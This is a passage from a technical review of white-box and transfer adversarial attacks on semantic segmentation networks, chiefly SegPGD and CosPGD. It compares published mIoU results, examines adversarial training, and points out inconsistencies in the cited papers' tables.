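SegPGD remains stronger than PGD on adversarially trained models even after many steps. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet with 3-step PGD, and its mIoU on VOC was 13.89 after 100 steps of PGD but 9.67 after 100 steps of SegPGD. Going from 40 to 100 steps of PGD lowered this model's mIoU by less than 2 points, so changing the loss helped more than adding those 60 steps. SegPGD has much less room to improve on PGD on standard models, because 100 steps of PGD already bring the mIoU close to zero.

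These results compare SegPGD with PGD at the same α and T, but a better optimizer can make up for the plain loss. Halmosi and colleagues maximized ordinary cross-entropy over all pixels for 200 iterations, replacing PGD's sign steps with Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of past gradients and adapts the step for each colour value. On five of the six DeepLabV3 models trained on Cityscapes, this attack left a lower image-wise mIoU than 300 iterations with SegPGD's loss, for example 1.09 against 2.81 on the DDCAT model. The exception was the model trained only on PGD images, where ordinary cross-entropy left 20.66 and SegPGD's loss 17.74. Because the optimizers differ, these results don't establish that the plain loss is better. They do show that already misclassified pixels slow an attack without necessarily stopping it, and that SegPGD's advantage is clearest when the attacker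 uses plain sign steps.

### Training on SegPGD images

Adversarial training attacks the current model at every training step and trains it on the resulting images. If every image is adversarial, a k-step attack makes training take about k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training, as Croce and colleagues point out, so k has to be small. This makes an attack that is stronger after three or seven steps useful. Gu and colleagues replaced PGD with SegPGD in this procedure, with each batch half clean and half adversarial images.

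Training on SegPGD reportedly produced more robust models than training on PGD. A PSPNet trained on 7-step SegPGD had a clean mIoU of 74.5 on VOC and kept 17.0 after 100 steps of SegPGD. The PSPNet trained on 7-step PGD kept 16.97 after 100 steps of PGD, which is usually an easier test than SegPGD.

Stronger attacks have since cast doubt on this robustness. Gu and colleagues' trained models were not publicly available, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with the original code. They attacked each image with ten methods and kept the most damaging result. When half the training images were adversarial, the mIoU fell to 0.02 or less for both PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on both datasets. Even without the other attacks, SegPGD's own loss with the improved optimizer reduced the image-wise mIoU of the Cityscapes DeepLabV3 to 2.43.

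However, the new models may not be faithful copies. On VOC, the retrained PSPNet scored 51.59 on clean images, 17 points below the standard model in the same test, whereas Gu and colleagues reported a loss of only about 2 points. The originals might have been somewhat more robust, but DDCAT's original models, which Halmosi and colleagues could test directly, failed just as completely.

Halmosi and colleagues also trained models on adversarial images only. The table gives the usual mIoU on clean images and under the ten attacks.

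| Model and dataset | PGD training: clean | PGD training: attacked | SegPGD training: clean | SegPGD training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 24.31 | 5.37 | 23.27 | 5.88 |
| DeepLabV3, VOC | 24.70 | 5.70 | 24.15 | 6.20 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 32.74 | 16.37 | 31.19 | 20.29 |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 34.79 | 15.73 | 33.32 | 20.72 |

Under these conditions SegPGD is the better attack to train on, by about half a point on VOC and 4 to 5 points on Cityscapes. The difference in pixel accuracy on Cityscapes is larger: PSPNet reaches 69.84% when trained on SegPGD and 51.45% when trained on PGD. But all these models lost about half or more of their mIoU on clean images, which few users would accept. Standard versions scored between 66 and 69 in the same tests.

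A loss that makes an attack stronger doesn't always make adversarial training more effective. Croce and colleagues trained with their own attack losses, including the one that ignores misclassified pixels, and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. They obtained much more robust models by starting from a backbone that had already been adversarially trained to classify images. In 2025, *RP-PGD* described existing attacks as still too weak for adversarial training and proposed one that sorts pixels into three regions instead of two, concentrating on correctly classified pixels and those near a boundary.

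## How much stronger are later white-box attacks?

At the same ε, later attacks have lowered the mIoU of some models by about 10 points more than SegPGD does. The difference comes from better losses, better optimizers, and running several attacks on each image and keeping the most damaging result. On standard models at ε = 8/255, later attacks have little room to improve on SegPGD.

### A smooth weight instead of a split

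Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced SegPGD's split into right and wrong pixels with a weight that changes gradually. Their loss is

L = Σᵢ cos(pᵢ, yᵢ) · CEᵢ,

where pᵢ is the vector of class probabilities that the softmax gives for pixel i, and yᵢ is its one-hot label. The cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Because yᵢ contains a single 1, the cosine equals the probability of the correct class divided by the length of pᵢ. It runs from 0, when the correct class has no probability, to 1, when it has all of it. CosPGD keeps PGD's random start, sign step and clipping. It has no λ and no schedule, so the attacker doesn't have to fix T in advance.

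In the two-class example, the cosine is 0.053 for the wrong pixel with p = 0.05 and almost exactly 1 for the secure pixel with p = 0.99. If the attacker uses these values as fixed weights during each step, the wrong pixel counts 5 times as much as the secure one, compared with 95 times as much under PGD.

However, the formula puts the cosine inside the gradient, so the attack also accounts for how the weight changes. The product of cosine and cross-entropy is 0.01 at p = 0.99, peaks at 0.51 near p = 0.41 and falls to 0.16 at p = 0.05. Increasing this product lowers p for the secure pixel, but it pulls the wrong pixel back up towards p = 0.41. At p = 0.05, this pull is about 11 times as strong as the push on the secure pixel. With two classes, a pixel at 0.41 is still wrong, so the pull doesn't undo the attack. With more classes, 0.41 may be the highest probability, and the pixel could become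 correct again. This calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Agnihotri and colleagues, who describe the cosine as a way of giving wrong pixels a smaller loss.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that a small change in the logits can change CosPGD's weight only a little. In attacks on DeepLabV3, they also found that CosPGD's gradients changed direction less often between steps than those of PGD or SegPGD. The proof covers only the weight and doesn't guarantee that the attack ends at a more damaging image.

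### CosPGD against SegPGD

CosPGD was clearly the strongest of the three attacks on standard models in its original tests. On VOC, 100 iterations of PGD lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3 to 6.79, SegPGD lowered it to 2.69, and CosPGD lowered it almost to zero. The table shows mIoU for a small SegFormer on ADE20K, which has 150 classes.

| ε | Iterations | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
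| 2/255 | 10 | 5.36 | 3.69 | 2.18 |
| 2/255 | 100 | 3.30 | 2.19 | 1.37 |
| 8/255 | 3 | 3.38 | 2.31 | 0.98 |
| 8/255 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

At 2/255, CosPGD did as much damage in 10 iterations as SegPGD did in 100. An iteration takes about as long in both attacks, so CosPGD needed about a tenth of the time.

CosPGD's advantage over SegPGD shrinks on more robust models. Agnihotri and colleagues ran both attacks with the same adaptive optimizer on a UPerNet (another segmentation head) with a ConvNeXt backbone, which Croce and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. At 8/255 on VOC, CosPGD was slightly stronger after 10 iterations, reducing mIoU to 43.73, compared with 44.46 for SegPGD. After 300 iterations SegPGD was stronger, reducing mIoU to 38.69, compared with 39.52 for CosPGD.

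Croce and colleagues had found a much worse result for CosPGD. In their 18 tests, SegPGD left a lower mIoU than CosPGD 17 times and tied once. Differences in implementation could explain part of this conflict. When Agnihotri and colleagues replaced the softmax over the logits with a sigmoid, which treats each class separately, CosPGD left the robust UPerNet with an mIoU of 44.05 instead of 39.52.

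*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest comparison so far, using the same optimizer and 300 iterations for every loss. CosPGD left a lower mIoU than SegPGD in all 12 tests on standard and DDCAT-trained PSPNets, by up to 4.3 points, at budgets of 1/255 or less. In nine tests on Croce and colleagues' more robust models, at 4/255 to 12/255, SegPGD was ahead in six and CosPGD in two, and no gap exceeded 1 point. CosPGD is therefore a better choice than SegPGD for models with little robustness, but neither is clearly better on the most robust models.

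### Losses that aim at other pixels

Croce and colleagues proposed three losses. One is the masked cross-entropy, which corresponds to λ = 0 throughout. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the one-hot label. Its gradient at the logits vanishes as p approaches 0, so a badly misclassified pixel stops influencing the attack without any need to sort pixels into right and wrong. This happens only at very low p. By the same kind of calculation as before, a wrong pixel at p = 0.05 still has 21 times the influence of the secure pixel, and the two have equal influence only when the wrong pixel's p has fallen to about 0.001.

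The third loss, the balanced masked loss, is designed to lower mIoU. An attacker can't optimize mIoU one image at a time, because it depends on counts over the whole test set. But a class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly, since false positives only enlarge the denominator. Lowering that share for every class therefore lowers an upper bound on mIoU. The loss does this by dividing each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of training pixels in its class. If the training set had four times as many road pixels as person pixels, each person pixel would get four times the weight of a road pixel.

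On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, the balanced version of the masked loss reduced mIoU to 6.7, compared with 10.3 for the unbalanced version, but left more pixels correct (36.9% against 31.5%).

Matyasko and colleagues' attack, TsallisPGD, instead multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q) and raises q steadily from −2 to 1. At the start, the wrong pixel in the two-class example has about 1% of the secure pixel's influence. Halfway through, the two pixels have roughly equal influence, and at the end the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The schedule resembles SegPGD's, but the weight is smooth. TsallisPGD had the best average rank of the six attacks they compared, for both pixel accuracy and mIoU.

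They didn't include the balanced masked loss, however. Both papers report results for nine of the same tests on robust models, and in seven of them, Croce and colleagues' balanced loss gives a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD. At 12/255 on VOC, for example, the balanced loss left an mIoU of 6.7, compared with 9.7 for TsallisPGD. The runs are separate, but they suggest that TsallisPGD is not the strongest single attack on mIoU.

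### Several attacks on each image

Different losses leave different images intact, so an attacker can run several and keep the most damaging result for each image. Croce and colleagues combined their three losses this way in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). Each loss gets one run of 300 iterations with their adaptive optimizer, with 90 at twice the permitted budget ε, 90 at 1.5ε, and the last 120 at ε. They added the larger budgets because their attacks sometimes got stuck at ε. This scheme did more damage in almost every case than 300 iterations at a constant ε or three restarts of 100 iterations each. Increasing the run to 500 iterations did too little extra damage to justify the added computation.

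Choosing the worst result for each image is easy for pixel accuracy but not for mIoU, because replacing one image changes the counts for whole classes. SEA starts from the single attack with the lowest mIoU, then goes through the images and switches to another attack's version wherever that lowers the overall mIoU. It stops when no switch helps, usually after 5 to 10 rounds.

Halmosi and colleagues combined ten attacks at a budget of 8/255. Four, including one with SegPGD's loss, came from an earlier version of SEA. Two used the Adam optimizer, one to maximize cross-entropy and the other to minimize the cosine similarity between the logits and the labels, without CosPGD's cross-entropy term. The other four, including two settings of DAG, search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and they clipped these perturbations to the budget afterwards.

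No single attack was strongest on every model. Among DeepLabV3 models trained on Cityscapes, the cosine attack lowered the standard model's image-wise mIoU to 0.00. On a model trained only on PGD images, the Jensen–Shannon loss was the strongest single attack, lowering mIoU to 17.15, while the ten attacks together lowered it to 15.86. On each of the six models, SegPGD's loss left mIoU 1.2 to 3.7 points higher than all ten attacks together did, even with the better optimizer.

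Three papers report attacks on the robust UPerNet on VOC, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall comes from SegPGD's loss and how much from its plain sign steps.

| mIoU on the robust UPerNet | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SegPGD, plain steps (Croce and colleagues) | 41.4 | 15.8 |
| SegPGD, adaptive steps (Agnihotri and colleagues) | 38.7 | 11.3 |
| SegPGD, adaptive steps (Matyasko and colleagues) | 39.1 | 11.6 |
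| SEA (Croce and colleagues) | 34.6 | 5.5 |

The optimizer accounts for about 2 to 3 points of the gap at 8/255 and just over 4 at 12/255. The remaining 4 to 6 points come from the other losses and from combining them. At 4/255, the budget used to train this model, SegPGD and SEA were practically equal, at 64.8 and 64.9. SegPGD's shortfall therefore varies with the budget, so readers can't correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount.

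### What happened to the robust models

The stronger attacks removed all the apparent robustness of the best-known early defences. The table gives mIoU on VOC at 8/255.

| Model | Earlier report | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, DDCAT | 33.8 (Xu and colleagues, 6 steps of BIM); 10.51 (Gu and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD) | 0.0 (SEA); 0.00 (ten attacks) |
| PSPNet, trained on SegPGD | 17.0 (Gu and colleagues, 100 steps of SegPGD) | 0.02 (ten attacks, retrained model) |
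| UPerNet with smaller ConvNeXt, robust backbone | 34.6 (SEA) | 32.79 (ten attacks) |
| UPerNet with larger ConvNeXt, robust backbone | 36.4 (SEA) | 32.66 (ten attacks) |

DDCAT also fails well below the usual budget. SEA reduced the mIoU of DDCAT's PSPNet to 0.1 at 2/255. In Matyasko and colleagues' test, even ordinary cross-entropy with the better optimizer left only 8.3 at 1/255. That is lower than the 10.51 that Gu and colleagues measured at 8/255, although the two groups prepared the images differently.

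Agnihotri and colleagues also found a bug in DDCAT's original attack code, which assumed colour values from 0 to 1 when they ran from 0 to 255. With the code corrected, six steps of BIM left 39.07, higher than the 33.8 first reported, so the bug doesn't explain the inflated robustness. The short attack was the larger problem, since ten steps left only 26.90.

Croce and colleagues' own models held up much better. Under the ten attacks, the smaller model scored about 2 points lower than under SEA and the larger one about 4 points lower, and different image sizes may account for some of this. But Halmosi and colleagues also averaged the mIoU of individual images, and on this measure the smaller model fell from 74.07 to 13.20. The attacks tended to erase small objects and leave large ones. The usual mIoU pools pixels over the whole dataset, so a class can keep a good score if its large objects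 survive, and a model can look fairly robust even when it misses the small ones.

### What benchmarks use now

There is still no single standard. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models, runs PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 iterations each and reports the lowest mIoU. At 8/255, almost all the models failed completely, so the scores couldn't show which were more reliable. Differences between models were clearer under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each colour value.

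The benchmark uses 20 iterations on the grounds that this is enough to compare models. That is reasonable for standard models, but Gu and colleagues' ranking of defended models on VOC still changed after 20 steps of PGD.

Papers on new attacks use a wider range of baselines. *FSPGD* (2025) compares its attack with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD, DAG and RP-PGD. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues added two of SEA's losses but ran each attack separately. Other work still relies on attacks designed for classifiers. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) tests with FGSM, PGD and C&W, an older optimization-based attack, and describes such methods as the state of the art for segmentation.

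### What a SegPGD score can certify

A low SegPGD score proves that the model is vulnerable on the images tested, because the attack found perturbations within the budget that make it fail. No later attack can change that result. A high score, such as the SegPGD-trained PSPNet's 17.0, shows only that one search did not find such perturbations.

SegPGD also can't reliably rank models after only a few iterations. On VOC, it made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations, but the order reversed from five iterations onwards. CosPGD already showed DeepLabV3 as more robust after three.

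Combined attacks give a lower and more trustworthy upper limit on a model's robustness, but the true robustness may be lower still. All of SEA's attacks follow the model's gradients, so Croce and colleagues warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides or distorts those gradients (gradient masking). Unlike AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for testing image classifiers, SEA includes no attack that works without gradients.

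## Does the stronger white-box attack transfer better?

On standard models, SegPGD damages the source model more than PGD does, and CosPGD usually damages it more than either. This ranking doesn't carry over to other models. SegPGD transfers about as well as PGD, or slightly better. CosPGD mostly transfers worse than PGD in one 2025 paper, often by several points, but mostly better in another from the same year.

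An attack that is stronger than PGD on the source model may transfer no better than PGD, or it may transfer worse. If the target model's mIoU is the same under both attacks, the extra white-box strength is wasted but leaves the attacker no worse off. If the target's mIoU is higher under the stronger attack, PGD would have been the better choice.

### Three sets of experiments

*TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu et al., 2023) compares PGD with SegPGD on VOC. It uses four models, PSPNet and DeepLabV3 each with a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 backbone, and sets ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and T = 20. In eight of the source-target pairs, the models have different backbones. These pairs are a harder test of transfer, because a target that shares the source's backbone is often nearly as easy to fool as the source.

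*FSPGD*, first posted in February 2025, uses the same ε, α and T and also tests CosPGD. Its sources on VOC are the same four architectures, and its targets also include an FCN with a VGG-16 backbone. On Cityscapes it adds the Transformer-based models SegFormer and Mask2Former as both sources and targets. It tests 12 pairs on VOC and 26 on Cityscapes, and the source and target in each pair have different backbones.

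Song and colleagues (2025) ran the three attacks on both datasets against two targets, a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone and a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. They used three sources for each target and dataset, which made 12 source-target pairs. They set ε = 8/255 and, by default, T = 10, but don't state α. Their comparison doesn't name the sources' backbones, but its scores for their own attack match those in a fuller table. According to that table, the sources had a ResNet-50 backbone when the target was DeepLabV3+ and a MobileNet backbone when it was PSPNet.

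Song and colleagues report an "attack success rate" in percent, which they define as the clean mIoU minus the mIoU under attack, not the share of images or pixels that the attack fools. For example, PGD has a rate of 37.93% against DeepLabV3+ on VOC because it lowers the model's mIoU from 75.62 to 37.69. A higher rate is better for the attacker, and no rate can exceed the target's clean mIoU. Subtracting the rate from the clean mIoU gives the mIoU under attack, which is comparable with the results in the other two papers.

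Each of the three papers presents a new attack designed to transfer, and uses existing attacks such as PGD and SegPGD as baselines. The researchers had a reason to want weak baselines, but no obvious reason to favour one baseline over another and little reason to check small differences between them carefully.

### SegPGD gains little

Jia and colleagues and *FSPGD* share eight pairs on VOC. The table gives the target's mIoU, with the backbone's depth after each model's name.

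| Source → target | PGD, Jia and colleagues | SegPGD, Jia and colleagues | PGD, *FSPGD* | SegPGD, *FSPGD* | CosPGD, *FSPGD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet-50 → PSPNet-101 | 36.91 | 36.76 | 54.73 | 54.10 | 56.63 |
| PSPNet-50 → DeepLabV3-101 | 38.59 | 38.31 | 59.41 | 58.95 | 64.37 |
| DeepLabV3-50 → PSPNet-101 | 32.49 | 31.43 | 52.96 | 52.05 | 56.82 |
| DeepLabV3-50 → DeepLabV3-101 | 33.81 | 33.25 | 56.35 | 56.50 | 61.36 |
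| PSPNet-101 → PSPNet-50 | 31.67 | 30.44 | 55.39 | 53.56 | 57.74 |
| PSPNet-101 → DeepLabV3-50 | 31.18 | 29.97 | 55.39 | 54.03 | 58.50 |
| DeepLabV3-101 → PSPNet-50 | 31.23 | 30.62 | 59.36 | 54.47 | 58.83 |
| DeepLabV3-101 → DeepLabV3-50 | 30.67 | 30.15 | 55.54 | 53.96 | 58.54 |

The VOC table in *FSPGD* still has ResNet-101 in its column headings for the last four rows, but these targets must be the ResNet-50 versions because the text rules out pairs with a shared backbone. The scores support this conclusion. PGD on PSPNet-101 leaves that model at 10.13, so the 55.39 in the column headed PSPNet-101 must belong to a different model.

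In the tests by Jia and colleagues, PGD reduced the four source models' mIoU to between 2.88 and 4.60, and SegPGD reduced it to less than half of that, between 1.36 and 2.09. SegPGD also lowered the target models' mIoU more than PGD did in all eight source-target pairs, but only by 0.15 to 1.23 points. On average, PGD lowered the targets' mIoU by about 46 points, and SegPGD lowered it by a further 0.7.

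A larger gain on the source model also didn't reliably bring a larger gain on the targets. SegPGD's largest improvement over PGD was 2.51 points, with PSPNet-50 as the source, but the two targets lost only 0.15 and 0.28 points more than under PGD. With PSPNet-101 as the source, the white-box gain was the smallest, at 1.52 points, but the targets lost 1.23 and 1.21 points more. Four sources are too few to establish that a larger white-box gain brings a smaller gain in transfer.

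Jia and colleagues also ran PGD with only the first stage of their attack, which uses a loss of the same form as SegPGD's, with different weights for correct and wrong pixels. With PSPNet-50 as the source, this attack was weaker than SegPGD on the source model (2.80 against 2.09) but slightly stronger on both ResNet-101 targets (36.38 against 36.76, and 38.03 against 38.31). The differences on the targets are at least as large as SegPGD's gains over PGD there, so the choice of weights may matter as much for transfer as using weights at all.

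They write that there is always a trade-off between white-box performance and transfer. Their comparison of SegPGD with PGD doesn't show one, since SegPGD did better on every source and every target, although its advantage nearly disappeared on the target models.

The VOC results in *FSPGD* are similar. SegPGD lowered the target's mIoU more than PGD did in 11 of 12 pairs, including all four with the FCN as the target. Most of the gains were below 1 point. The largest, 4.89 points from DeepLabV3-101 to PSPNet-50, was more than twice the next largest.

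The table counts the pairs in which each attack lowered mIoU more than PGD did. On Cityscapes, SegPGD did so in only 10 of 26 pairs.

| Pairs in *FSPGD* | Number of pairs | SegPGD ahead of PGD | CosPGD ahead of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ResNet source, ResNet target | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| VOC, ResNet source, FCN target | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet source, ResNet target | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Cityscapes, ResNet source, Transformer target | 8 | 3 | 2 |
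| Cityscapes, Transformer source | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 21 | 10 |

On Cityscapes, SegPGD transferred worse than PGD in six of the eight pairs of ResNet models, mostly by small margins. In those six, it left the target's mIoU 0.01, 0.05, 0.45, 0.93, 1.50 and 2.09 points higher than PGD did. In the other two, it left the mIoU 0.01 and 0.54 points lower. Averaged over all eight pairs, the target's mIoU was 17.64 after SegPGD and 17.08 after PGD, which is better described as no gain than as a slight loss.

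In Song and colleagues' tests, SegPGD transferred better than PGD in 10 of 12 pairs, and lowered mIoU by 1.6 points more on average over all 12. Its largest advantage was 4.36 points, from PSPNet to DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes. It did worse than PGD in two pairs, both against PSPNet on VOC, by just over 1 point each. This is the most favourable of the three results for SegPGD, but the gain is still small compared with the 15 to 44 points by which PGD lowered the targets' mIoU.

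### CosPGD loses in one paper and gains in another

In *FSPGD*, CosPGD was far stronger than PGD on the source model but mostly weaker on the targets. With PSPNet-50 as the source on VOC, PGD lowered the source's score to 7.72, SegPGD to 5.41 and CosPGD to 1.84. On the same adversarial images, DeepLabV3-101 scored 59.41, 58.95 and 64.37, compared with 82.88 on clean images. CosPGD therefore lowered the target's score by about 18.5 points and PGD by 23.5, so switching from PGD to CosPGD lost about a fifth of the effect on the target.

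Over all 38 pairs, CosPGD did worse than PGD in 28 and better in 10, and it did worse than SegPGD in 30. The gap to PGD was largest between ResNet models, where CosPGD was behind in 15 of 16 pairs, by 3.0 points on average on VOC and 4.5 on Cityscapes. The two attacks were much closer in the other 22 pairs, where CosPGD was behind in 13, mostly by less than 1 point.

The attack from *RP-PGD*, designed for adversarial training, follows the same pattern. The table shows average scores from *FSPGD* for the four ResNet sources and for the eight pairs between ResNet models on each dataset.

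| Average mIoU | VOC, source | VOC, target | Cityscapes, source | Cityscapes, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.34 | 56.14 | 1.84 | 17.08 |
| SegPGD | 6.79 | 54.70 | 0.97 | 17.64 |
| CosPGD | 2.28 | 59.10 | 0.03 | 21.63 |
| RP-PGD | 0.54 | 65.15 | 0.04 | 22.00 |

On VOC, the attacks that were stronger on the source models were weaker on the targets, except for PGD, which was the weakest on the source but the second strongest on the targets. RP-PGD reduced the source's mIoU to almost zero, but it left the targets' mIoU 9 points higher than PGD did.

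On Cityscapes, PGD had already reduced the source models' mIoU to below 2, so CosPGD could lower it by less than 2 points more. Yet the target models' mIoU was 4.5 points higher under CosPGD than under PGD. Once the source's mIoU is close to zero, two sets of adversarial images with almost the same white-box score can affect another model quite differently.

Song and colleagues found the opposite for CosPGD. It transferred better than PGD in 10 of their 12 source-target pairs and better than SegPGD in 7. Across all 12 pairs, it lowered the target's mIoU by an average of 3.0 points more than PGD did. From DeepLabV1 to DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, for example, the target's mIoU was 20.60 under PGD and 13.49 under CosPGD. The largest exception was from DeepLabV1 to PSPNet on VOC, where the target's mIoU was 3.04 points higher under CosPGD than under PGD.

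Agnihotri and colleagues presented CosPGD as an efficient white-box attack, so poor transfer would not contradict their original claims. But the two sets of experiments found differences of several points in opposite directions. This is too large to dismiss as rounding or an unlucky random start, so the experiments must differ in some way that affects the results.

### What could explain the conflict?

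Song and colleagues used older DeepLab models and MobileNet backbones that *FSPGD* leaves out, but the choice of architectures explains less than it seems to, because one source-target pair is nearly the same in all three papers. The source is a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the target is a DeepLabV3 or DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone. The scores for Song and colleagues are converted to mIoU.

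| Dataset and target | Clean | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DeepLabV3 (Jia and colleagues) | 80.55 | 38.59 | 38.31 | not tested |
| VOC, DeepLabV3 (*FSPGD*) | 82.88 | 59.41 | 58.95 | 64.37 |
| VOC, DeepLabV3+ (Song and colleagues) | 75.62 | 36.60 | 35.48 | 34.01 |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 (*FSPGD*) | 67.16 | 19.35 | 19.34 | 26.65 |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ (Song and colleagues) | 64.12 | 25.59 | 21.23 | 19.68 |

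The two papers disagree about CosPGD as clearly here as in the full results. On Cityscapes, CosPGD left the target's score 7.30 points higher than PGD did in one paper and 5.91 points lower in the other. DeepLabV3+ adds a decoder to DeepLabV3, and nothing suggests that a decoder would reverse the ranking of two attacks. The papers may still have used quite different trained copies of these models.

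Transfer can vary widely between trained copies (checkpoints) of the same architecture. *FSPGD* and the paper by Jia and colleagues state the same ε, α and T, name the same architectures and report clean scores within 2.4 points of each other. Yet PGD attacks made on PSPNet-50 left PSPNet-101 with a score of 36.91 in one paper and 54.73 in the other. Across the eight source-target pairs that both papers test, the scores differ by 18 to 28 points, many times more than any difference between PGD and SegPGD.

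One possible reason is how the checkpoints were trained, since two models trained with the same code and settings may make more similar mistakes than two models from different places. Another is image size. *FSPGD* keeps the standard resolution and preprocessing of each model's public implementation, so if the source and target use different sizes, the adversarial image has to be resized. Arnab and colleagues found in 2017 that resizing can remove most of an attack's effect. PGD was also weaker on the source models in *FSPGD* (7.72 to 10.13, against 2.88 to 4.60), so the difference may come partly from how the two groups ran the attack and not only from the targets.

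However, these checkpoint effects apply to every attack on a pair of models, and a large shift in the level of transfer doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Both papers still find SegPGD slightly better than PGD on VOC. The checkpoints could explain the conflict only if they favoured CosPGD in particular. This is possible, but no one has tested it, since Jia and colleagues left CosPGD out.

The number of iterations is a more likely explanation. *FSPGD* uses 20, and Song and colleagues use 10 by default. Gu and colleagues found in 2021 that extra iterations can make adversarial images less effective on other models. If this decline starts sooner for CosPGD than for PGD, CosPGD could transfer better after 10 iterations and worse after 20. This remains a guess, because neither paper ran the three attacks with both 10 and 20 iterations.

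Song and colleagues' runs may have been in effect even shorter than the number of steps suggests. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the adversarial images, a logarithmic measure that is higher when the image has changed less. Changing every colour value by the full 8 levels would give a PSNR of about 30.1 decibels. Their own attack comes close, at 30.5 to 30.6, but PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD are at about 37.5 to 38.2, which corresponds to a typical (root mean square) change of only about 3.3 levels.

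Even a random start would normally change the image more than that, because values drawn uniformly from −8 to 8 have a root mean square of 4.6 levels. If Song and colleagues calculated the PSNR in the usual way, their three baselines probably started at or near the clean image and took steps too small to use the full budget. In *FSPGD*, each attack starts at a random point and can move a colour value by up to 40 levels in total, more than enough to cross the whole ε-ball. The two papers would then have compared CosPGD with PGD at quite different stages of the search.

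The CosPGD code may also differ, as it may have in Croce and colleagues' tests. In *FSPGD*, CosPGD reduced the VOC source models' scores to between 1.67 and 2.87, so that version clearly worked as a white-box attack. Song and colleagues report no white-box scores for the baselines, so their results can't show that the attack that transferred better was also stronger on the source model, although earlier tests on standard models make this likely.

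This gap weakens their paper as evidence on whether white-box strength carries over to other models. *FSPGD* is more direct evidence because it measures both white-box strength and transfer on the same images. But it doesn't show that its settings are the right ones, and an attacker who uses 10 small steps could well see what Song and colleagues saw. One experiment could settle most of the question by running the three attacks on the same checkpoints, with two step sizes and several values of T, and reporting scores for both source and target models.

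### Which differences are large enough to trust?

None of the three papers gives error bars for its comparison of these attacks. Song and colleagues repeated their own attack with different random seeds and found little variation, but didn't do this for the baselines. Gu and colleagues reported two figures for the same DDCAT model under a 100-step white-box attack, and these differ by about 0.3 points. The variation on a target model could be larger or smaller.

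The tables also contain errors. In *FSPGD*, one RP-PGD score on Cityscapes is 490.6, which is impossible for a percentage. SegFormer's score under SegPGD from PSPNet-101 is listed as 60.41, almost its clean score of 60.58, while PGD and CosPGD leave it at 48.83 and 50.75. SegPGD from PSPNet-50 to Mask2Former also has a score of 60.41, so someone probably copied the number into the wrong cell. If the true score is below 48.83, SegPGD beat PGD in 11 of the 26 Cityscapes pairs instead of 10.

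Two other errors involve whole columns or rows. The clean scores of DeepLabV3-50 and PSPNet-101 are swapped between two Cityscapes tables, so a pair of column headings may be wrong in one of them. This doesn't affect the comparison between attacks, because all attacks in a column have the same target. In a test on adversarially trained targets, the eight scores for RP-PGD from one source are identical to those for PGD, to two decimals. Similarly, in Song and colleagues' table, two attacks have the same three scores against DeepLabV3+ on VOC, though they differ in all the other columns.

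Errors like these make any single cell doubtful, including SegPGD's 4.89-point gain in transfer from DeepLabV3-101 to PSPNet-50. They matter less for a pattern that repeats across many cells.

The 16 pairs between ResNet models in *FSPGD* are weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, though, because they come from only eight sets of adversarial images, each tested on two targets. A set that happened to transfer unusually well would raise the results for both of its pairs. Still, CosPGD did worse than PGD in all eight sets when results were averaged over the two targets. If the two attacks were equally good and the sets independent, the chance of CosPGD doing worse in all eight would be 1 in 256. The sets aren't fully independent either, since they share the code and the test images, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

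A cautious reader could treat any difference below 1 point as a tie. This threshold is arbitrary, but it is well above the 0.3 points from the repeated white-box test. The table applies it to all the pairs with different backbones.

| Comparison with PGD | Ahead by 1 point or more | Within 1 point | Behind by 1 point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegPGD, Jia and colleagues | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| SegPGD, *FSPGD* | 8 | 26 | 4 |
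| SegPGD, Song and colleagues | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| CosPGD, *FSPGD* | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| CosPGD, Song and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 1 |

SegPGD ties with PGD in 32 of the 58 comparisons, transfers better in 20 and transfers worse in six. One of those six involves the suspicious SegFormer score. An attacker who replaces PGD with SegPGD can expect the target's mIoU to stay about the same or fall by another point or two, and the switch is unlikely to make the attack much weaker.

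CosPGD is a riskier choice for transfer because two papers disagree on whether it transfers better than PGD. In *FSPGD*, it did worse than PGD in every comparison where the two differed by at least 1 point, by up to 7.30 points. In Song and colleagues' tests, it did better in nearly every such comparison, by up to 7.11 points. Averaging the two papers' results would suggest that CosPGD transfers about as well as PGD, which neither paper found.

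## How much depends on the source and target models?

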